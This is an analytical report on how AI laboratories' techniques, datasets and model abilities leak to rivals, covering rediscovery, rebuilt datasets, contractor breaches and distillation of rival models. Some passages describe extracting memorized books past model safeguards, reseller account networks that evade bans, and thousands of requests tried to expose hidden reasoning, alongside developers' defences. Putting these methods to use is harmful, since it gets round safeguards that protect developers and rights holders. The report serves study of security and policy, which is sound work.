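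### The case for a lockdown

Advocates of locking down the leading AI laboratories think the secrets are well worth protecting and can be protected. They expect the techniques behind the next generations of AI to be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in compute, which would make leaks more damaging than chip smuggling. Thousands of people may have access to the secrets now, but perhaps only dozens need the details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms are an encouraging precedent, because many have kept methods secret that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

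Withholding a single measurement can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected, as happened in the wartime atomic projects. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. Without Fermi's result to correct the error, the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the German project had many other problems.

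The opposing view, that secrecy slows the laboratory that practises it and fails anyway, is stronger when other teams rediscover techniques quickly. Suppose a lockdown slows a laboratory by 10%, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress every year. If several capable teams are working on the same problems, stopping every leak may delay a follower by only about a month, as in the earlier example with a rediscovery rate of 1.5 per year, and the laboratory would be worse off within a year. At a rediscovery rate of 0.1 per year, the same security would gain 20 months, far more than the progress lost to the lockdown.

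Advocates reply that the slowdown would still benefit the country as a whole, but that a single company has too little reason to accept it because the company might lose customers to a less careful American competitor. That argument is sound if a foreign rival depends heavily on American ideas, but much weaker if the rival has developed important techniques of its own, as DeepSeek has.

The disagreement is therefore about how hard the techniques are to rediscover. A laboratory could reserve its strictest protection for the hardest ones. RAND's study leaves that choice to each laboratory but warns that guarding a few obvious secrets may not be enough, because the most important ideas are often simple and easy to pass on.

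### Copied techniques and the compute gap

Even a follower that copies everything may not catch up. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute gains less from copying than it seems to, because the leader can copy too. Large laboratories still read academic papers, and they can study whatever their open competitors release. Some techniques, such as the transformer, also favour the leader because they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

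If techniques improve threefold a year, the rate RAND cites, they take about two years to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. To match the leader's current model with a tenth of the compute, a follower would therefore need techniques about two years ahead of the leader's, and copying can at best make its techniques as good as the leader's.

Companies that copy techniques also still need to do research. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, presumably because a technique that works for one model needs adjusting for another. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run for DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research. Outside analysts estimate that the company has spent more than $500 million on hardware.

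R1 looks like a counterexample because Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute behind o1, though the figure for o1 is a speculative guess. Part of the explanation is that reasoning was an unusually large advance and still new, so every laboratory had easy improvements left to find. DeepSeek had also caught up only with o1, not with OpenAI, which had announced o1's much stronger successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. Catching up with a particular model still matters a great deal if that model is dangerous.

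Epoch AI does not rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could close a tenfold gap, and it admits that the evidence is limited. Its conclusion is still more plausible than the claim that techniques alone decide who leads, because the company with more compute can also run more experiments to find the next technique.

### Secrets that nobody outside knows about

GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 are a biased sample of secret techniques. Their developers announced them, the results impressed people, and many teams wanted to match them. If a laboratory discovered a technique in 2023 and still keeps it secret, outsiders don't know there is anything to reproduce, so the technique appears in no list of reproductions. Estimates based on the known cases therefore understate how long secrets last.

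Averaging only the secrets that rivals have already rediscovered can greatly underestimate how long secrets last. Suppose laboratories make 100 secret discoveries at the same time, and rivals have a constant chance of rediscovering each one in any given month. Half are easy to rediscover and last six months on average, while the other half last five years on average. After two years, rivals will have found about 66 of the 100, including nearly all of the easy ones. Those 66 will have lasted about seven months on average, but the true average for all 100 is 33 months.

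Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count each survivor as having lived at least that long. A similar correction here would add two years to the total time for each of the 34 secrets still kept, then divide by the 66 that ended. The result, 20 months, is still too low but much closer to the truth. Outsiders can't make this correction for AI because they don't know how many secrets remain. The laboratories could if they kept dated lists of their techniques and recorded when each one first appeared elsewhere.

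The record also misses some fast leaks. A company that learns a rival's method from a new employee has good reason to keep quiet, and a state that steals one has even more. Missing these leaks makes secrets seem to last longer than they do, which partly offsets the opposite bias from missing secrets that have held. But a follower with a powerful new technique usually wants to sell the resulting model, and its competitors will then notice the improvement. A secret that holds produces no such sign, so the record probably still makes techniques seem to spread faster than they do.

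If a developer has revealed a technique through an impressive product, and several rivals have the compute to use it, a reasonable guess at the raw lag is four to seven months. The public cases give little guidance on techniques that leave no trace in a product. Such secrets can last a long time. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for sixteen years, though AI is a much more crowded field.

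## How proprietary datasets are rebuilt or exposed

When DeepSeek released R1, it withheld the training data, as most developers of open-weight models do. According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the makers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek disclose little about which data they used or in what proportions. How long this secrecy delays a follower depends mainly on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | Examples | How a follower can get its own |
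|---|---|---|
| Public web | Articles, forum posts, captioned pictures | Download the same pages |
| Books and archives | Novels, textbooks, newspaper back issues | Buy, license or pirate them |
| Paid human work | Expert answers, judgements, practice tasks | Hire similar people |
| User records | Conversations, corrections, accepted suggestions | Attract users |

For some purposes, a follower can also use the answers of a rival's model instead.

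### Text and pictures from the web

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on a collection of web pages called WebText. It released neither the collection nor the code that produced it, but it described the method, which OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* summarises. OpenAI took every link with a score of at least three posted on the discussion site Reddit up to December 2017, downloaded the pages, and removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles. Reddit's users had in effect already selected the pages worth reading, and anyone could use their votes.

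Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, soon rebuilt WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the web page for the students' version, OpenWebText, dates from 29 April, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Hugging Face lists OpenWebText at about 40 gigabytes.

The students then trained their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model, using about $50,000 of computing time. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test collections. They couldn't tell whether they had cleaned the data the way OpenAI had, but any difference evidently didn't matter much. In February 2023 people downloaded OpenWebText about 1.2 million times, more than any other dataset on Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language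 dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Volunteers later built substitutes for two larger OpenAI datasets.

| OpenAI's dataset | Public substitute | Size of substitute | Raw lag | Test of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText, for GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 40 gigabytes | About ten weeks | A full-size copy of GPT-2 performed similarly |
| Training mix for GPT-3 | The Pile | 886 gigabytes | Seven months | Better than plain web text in GPT-2-sized models |
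| Captioned pictures, for CLIP | LAION-400M | 413 million pairs | At most ten months | One small image generator |

EleutherAI assembled The Pile from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and an updated OpenWebText. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) compared the dataset with two others drawn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. As expected, models trained on The Pile were better at predicting every type of text in it, but they also did better on separate tests. The researchers couldn't afford to train a model the size of GPT-3, so their results don't show whether The Pile was as good as OpenAI's own mixture.

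CLIP is a model that judges how well a caption fits a picture. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million picture-caption pairs and released the model but never the data. The volunteer group LAION built a replacement dataset by searching Common Crawl for pictures with captions and using CLIP to discard the pairs that matched badly.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) tested LAION-400M only by training a small image generator on 7.2 million of its image-text pairs, and did not compare it with OpenAI's dataset. Its adoption by other researchers is better evidence of its usefulness. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that most public replications of CLIP rely on open web datasets, most commonly LAION's, the largest of which has 5.85 billion pairs.

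With datasets like these, nearly all of the raw lag is delay, because the students could have downloaded the pages in WebText on the day OpenAI described it. All three delays were therefore brief, but OpenAI had told outsiders roughly where its data came from. If a developer reveals nothing about its sources, followers must find a good mixture by experiment, which takes compute. Such a developer is mostly protecting a technique, since anyone can still download the pages.

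The best open datasets now support good small models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers released the data mixture, code and weights from every stage. The model uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token, and it matched or beat open-weight models that use a similar number per token. Comparing models this way gives it an advantage over any rival with fewer total weights. *Puro-2B* (2026) found that three other small models with public training recipes matched or beat several open-weight models of similar size on some tests.

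Fully open models generally still trail open-weight ones, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on one of the larger fully open families. Data may explain only part of that gap, because the companies behind the strongest models also have more compute and better techniques. Outsiders cannot isolate the effect of data because they cannot train the same model once on a company's proprietary data and once on open data.

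### Books, and how much of them a model remembers

Many developers have built their book collections from the same pirate libraries. About an eighth of The Pile was Books3, a copy of one such library with more than 190,000 copyrighted books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every leading language model has learned from pirated books. Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books to comply with the law. A rival could buy the same books, so the barrier is mostly money and legal risk. An unpublished archive under an exclusive licence would presumably be harder to replace.

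The evidence that competitors hold the same books comes partly from their finished models. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can repeat passages from its training data word for word, and in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to do so. Developers have since added filters and trained their models to refuse requests for such passages, but two studies in 2026 showed that these safeguards often fail.

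Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four commercial models. For the first Harry Potter novel, they obtained these shares of the text, counting only long passages that were almost identical to the original:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
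| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These are the best single runs for an extremely popular book. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, most of them chosen because an open-weight model had already memorised them unusually well. Even so, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of books not used in the fine-tuning. When fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on other authors' books, the models reproduced an average of 49% of a book's words. That figure counts every match of at least five words across 100 attempts per excerpt. Only 5.6% of the matched words were in passages of 50 words or more, so those passages covered roughly 3% of a typical book. In an extreme case, OpenAI's model reproduced 69% of *Coraline*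 in passages of that length.

The three models had also memorized much the same parts of the same books. Of the 81 books tested, 80 were in Books3 or another pirate library. Most of the long passages did not appear in two huge collections of web text, which suggests that the developers had complete copies of the books, not just quotations from websites. DeepSeek apparently had much the same books as its American competitors, so a lack of books is unlikely to have held it back.

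Extraction is a poor way to steal a dataset, however. Ahmed and colleagues supplied the opening words of each book, and Liu and colleagues supplied summaries of excerpts from each book. Both teams checked the output against the real text. A thief who had never seen the data would have trouble telling memorized text from invented text. The amounts recovered are also tiny. An 80,000-word novel is about a hundred-millionth of an 8-trillion-token training set.

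In *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, the lawyer Tishler (2026) warns that the same mechanism could reveal confidential business documents. That is plausible, but neither team tested it. Models memorize text better when it appears many times in the training data, as passages from famous novels do, whereas a private set of expert answers may appear only once. Extraction is more useful for finding out which sources a rival used, and a follower who knows the sources can often get them elsewhere.

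### Work by paid experts

Web pages and books rarely show a doctor correcting a model's diagnosis or a programmer setting it a task that can be checked automatically. Developers pay for such material, often through contractors. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other professionals for this work. By September 2025 its annualized revenue had reached $500 million, so matching what the biggest developers buy is expensive.

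A contractor that serves several competitors can expose all of them with a single lapse. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had kept project material for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. A manual may be worth more to a rival than the examples workers produce from it, because it explains what the customer wants and how to judge an answer.

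People can also take such material with them when they change jobs. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale executive had taken more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor, his new employer (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). The documents the complaint singles out concerned strategy for a large customer, not training data.

The breach at Mercor was much larger. In March 2026 TeamPCP, which hacked Mistral two months later, planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' claims:

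| Material | Size |
|---|---|
| Video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |

These items account for the entire four terabytes, and none is obviously a customer's dataset. The loss could still be serious, because text takes up little space. All of OpenWebText would fill about 1% of the total, and a manual would fill almost none of it. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) describes unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of secret projects had leaked. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

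No rival developer is publicly known to have trained a model on material from either contractor. This is weak evidence that none did, because Lapsus$ offered the Mercor data for auction and a buyer would have good reason to keep the purchase secret. But the outsiders who got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview reportedly used information from the breach.

Meta stopped working with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. According to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still customers in July, and Mercor was in talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation. The three customers may have concluded that they had lost little, or they may have had no better supplier.

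A follower with enough money can buy similar data instead of stealing it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers. If it succeeds, they will be able to order work from a company that already supplies OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor couldn't lawfully hand over another client's dataset, but its experts would bring the same knowledge and some of the same experience. Nobody has published the dates needed to measure how long it takes to rebuild a dataset this way. Recruiting specialists and writing thousands of tasks probably takes months, and considerably longer for a developer that first has to learn which tasks are worth buying.

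### Records of a product's own users

Records of how people use a product are probably the hardest of the four kinds of data to copy. A popular chatbot or programming tool gives its developer a continuous record of what people ask for, where they lose patience and which suggestions they keep. A rival needs its own users to collect similar records, since it can't download them from the web or order them from a contractor, and it needs a product that is already good to attract those users.

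The evidence that exclusive user records delay competitors is thin, because it rests mostly on the lack of another source for those records. We know of no well-documented attempt to rebuild a leading company's user records, and no public measurement of how much worse its models would be without them, so we can't tell whether the delay is short or long.

A follower may not need user records at all. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics before its chatbot became widely popular. However, user records should matter relatively little in mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They may matter much more for writing, or for long office tasks with no single right answer. Contractors can imitate users in such work, but they have to guess what real customers would want.

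User records can also leak through suppliers. After a 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a company that helps developers use open models, the software maker Notion acknowledged that the exposed data included some of its customers' AI chat transcripts (Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026)). Such a leak seriously harms privacy, but one batch of transcripts is a poor substitute for the full record, which grows every day.

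### Celera and the human genome

Most of these delays are short, but losing access to data for a year or two can have effects that last longer. The best measurement of these effects comes from Williams (2013), *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, which examined what happened when a company controlled part of the human genome for up to two years.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each stretch of DNA online within 24 hours of reading it. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but commercial users had to negotiate a licence and nobody could redistribute the data. Celera controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes in this way until the public project sequenced them too. Its control ended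 gene by gene, and the public project finished the work in 2003.

Williams found a reduction of roughly 20–30% in both research and diagnostic tests for Celera's genes, after adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. The unadjusted gaps are larger. By 2009 each Celera gene had been the subject of 1.2 scientific papers on average, against 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. But the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, so Celera's may have been less interesting to begin with.

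She also made two comparisons that are less open to this objection. First, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased as soon as Celera's control ended. Second, she compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it became public, so the extra year of Celera's control was close to randomly assigned.

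Both groups of genes were soon attracting similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists still knew less about the genes released later, as measured by whether they had linked a gene to a disease or other trait, and the gap remained several years later. Williams could not reject the possibility that each extra year of control permanently set research back by a full year. This is not proof, since the gap was statistically significant in only some years, but a lasting delay is what one would expect if the researchers who started late worked at the same pace as everyone else.

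A follower that obtains an AI dataset a year late may likewise be a year late with everything it learns from experimenting on it. Secrecy might hinder the follower more than Celera's contracts hindered geneticists, who could at least see the data. But an AI developer can often train on other data, whereas a scientist studying a particular gene has no substitute for its sequence. Williams also measured all research on a gene, not one competitor's efforts to catch up.

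Her estimates don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, so research on many genes may have started earlier. Similarly, AI companies might commission fewer expert datasets if they had to share them immediately. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew all the data would be free by 2003.

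## Training on a rival model's answers

A developer that wants expert answers to train on can pay doctors and programmers to write them. It can also ask a rival's model the questions and train on its replies, a method called distillation. The developer's model then gains some of the rival model's ability without the developer needing access to the rival's chips, weights, code or datasets.

### How distillation works

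A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Researchers originally used "distillation" to mean training a small model, the student, to match all of these probabilities in a larger one, the teacher. Training reduces this quantity at each step:

> loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

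The sum covers every possible next token. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a student that can see those numbers learns from a single example that the second word is a reasonable alternative. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the teacher picked. The formula treats that word as having a probability of 100% and the others zero, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that developers who distil their own models can also train the student on the teacher's inner activations, which outsiders can't see.

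To distil a closed model, a follower sends it questions in the field where it wants its own model to improve. It filters out poor answers, for example by running any code they contain, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

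A rival model's answers are valuable because they reflect the compute, techniques and data used to train it. Suppose the model learned to solve a hard kind of problem by attempting each one a hundred times and keeping the attempt that worked. A follower can buy one good solution without spending compute on the other ninety-nine attempts. An answer can also reflect an unpublished training technique or an expensive set of expert examples without revealing either. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. A developer can save the answer and train on it as often as it likes.

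### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers |
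| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating several tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once, and when Anthropic closed one, another took its place. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower with a working system can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it comes out.

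Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the three companies and supports tighter chip controls. It used the disclosure to argue that China's rapid progress does not prove those controls have failed. It described its evidence, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the underlying records. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found a sceptical reaction online. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement may make Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

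Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and get round the company's access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. These companies also compete with Chinese developers, so they have an interest in accusing them. The US government has its own intelligence sources, but it too has an interest, because it has a policy to defend. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad.

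None of the six firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. eSecurity Planet reports that China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique.

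Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times February's total for all three companies. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot over the same months and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the defences Anthropic announced in February clearly did not end the practice.

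The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and kept some of those answers for training. Customers' questions will often be less useful for training than questions researchers choose for that purpose.

### What Chinese documents reveal

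For its November 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the material.

In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They trained a smaller model on these plans so that it could organise such work.

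These documents are more persuasive than a competitor's accusation, because the people who did the work wrote many of them. But the examples Reuters describes mostly concern small or specialised models. They establish that the practice is common in China, but not how much it contributed to the country's best models.

In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to use American models. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country. When US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official.

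### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek has published some of the clearest measurements of what a student model can learn. It used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
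|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 97% of R1's score on MATH, 91% on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The smallest did almost as well on MATH but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

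The final training step is very cheap. A standard approximation is:

> training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. Training the largest student on them once would take roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. But distillation did not replace Alibaba's earlier training of the Qwen model on a huge amount of general text.

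The proper measure of the saving is how much more compute a model would have needed to reach the same scores without a teacher. Epoch AI found that it would have needed several times as much for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. A gain that varies this much between tests is a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, which can therefore account for at most a sixfold saving there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

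From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably can't close it. If efficiency improves 2.5 times per year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 30 months to match the leader's current model. If distillation triples the value of the follower's compute, it needs about 16. Perfect protection against distillation would then add about 14 months, a medium delay. The delay would be about nine months if distillation doubled the value of that compute, and 21 months if it multiplied it by five.

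Some of the alleged campaigns were easily large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. This assumes at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. At the same length, the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have contained only 1.5 billion tokens. DeepSeek may still have gained more from them than the token count suggests, since it allegedly also used Claude to grade other answers.

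### What a student doesn't learn

A small student model can't retain all of its teacher's knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad range of abilities, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. A follower may also choose questions that resemble a well-known test, and the student's score on that test will then exaggerate its general ability.

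Copying finished answers also gives a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A model writing software over many hours will face situations the rival model never encountered. Developers deal with this through reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI expects followers to need their own practice tasks, and enough compute to run them, even if they distil heavily. Export controls on chips therefore still hold back a company with unlimited access to a rival's answers.

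Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models do not reproduce all the abilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued that companies that build on distillation will be in trouble as detection improves.

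### The main cause of China's progress, or one of several?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the September advisory, the agencies similarly wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

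Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials attributed K3's abilities to distillation in July 2026, several experts replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published more detailed accusations against Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) covers OpenAI's. If these accusations are accurate, Moonshot did collect American models' answers, but how much of K3's ability came from those answers is still unknown.

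The Chinese developers' side has the better argument about whether distillation mattered most, though it may well understate how much it helped. A saving of about a year would be a large contribution. But a student model has to start from a strong general model, and DeepSeek has developed efficient techniques of its own. Showing that distillation mattered more than everything else would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without American models' answers, which nobody outside these companies can do. The official's claim is most plausible for coding and the use of software tools, which the alleged campaigns mainly targeted.

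### How developers defend their models

A developer can check who its customers are. Anthropic sometimes requires users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Resellers make this harder by spreading requests across many accounts. The campaigns in the February disclosure averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group. A follower may not even need accounts, since Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

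Developers also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, such as thousands of slightly different questions about one narrow skill. The American agencies recommend quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but The Next Web's report warns that innocent customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more ordinary customers than distillers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 50,000 ordinary customers, so about 70% of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to ordinary customers. Requiring several signals before acting would reduce the number of ordinary customers flagged,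 but more distillers would escape.

A third defence is to hide the model's reasoning. A student model learns more from a full solution than from the final answer alone, so developers often show customers only a summary of the steps. Attackers look for requests that make the model reveal the rest. Anthropic reports that one developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different approach. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the successful ones on a larger scale. A defence that stops 99.9% of approaches will still probably let about a dozen out of 12,000 through.

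The surest protection is to keep a model away from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, which is more widely available, because Fable had additional safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they considered less protected.

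By the end of September Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reports. If that is right, withholding Mythos did not keep a comparable ability from spreading for long, because Zhipu could develop it by other means, including training on other models' answers.

The same thing has happened on a larger scale. Chinese developers rushed to distil Google's newest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot made this switch. One developer's defences therefore delay a follower only by the time it takes to find another teacher model, plus any time lost if that model is worse. Strong defences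 at every leading company would lengthen the delay, but followers could still learn from open-weight models, which no developer can cut off.

### The late arrival of GLM-5.5

The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the best sign that the defences have slowed anyone. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the company had planned to release the model in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. One of them blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reports. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

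"Part of the delay" could mean anything from a few days to nearly all of it. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Zhipu was already selling, so it could easily be late for technical reasons. New American limits on renting chips abroad may now delay it further. If Zhipu releases it at the end of March 2027, it will be about four months late, so the safeguards will have caused only a short delay.

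A missed release date is also an imperfect measure of lost progress. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If so, its customers got much of the expected improvement on time. But safeguards could set a developer back without delaying a release, since a developer with fewer good answers to train on may release a weaker model on schedule. A better test would compare Chinese models' progress in coding and tool use with their progress in mathematics, where a program can check the work and a rival's answers matter less. If the safeguards are working, progress in coding and tool use should slow more.

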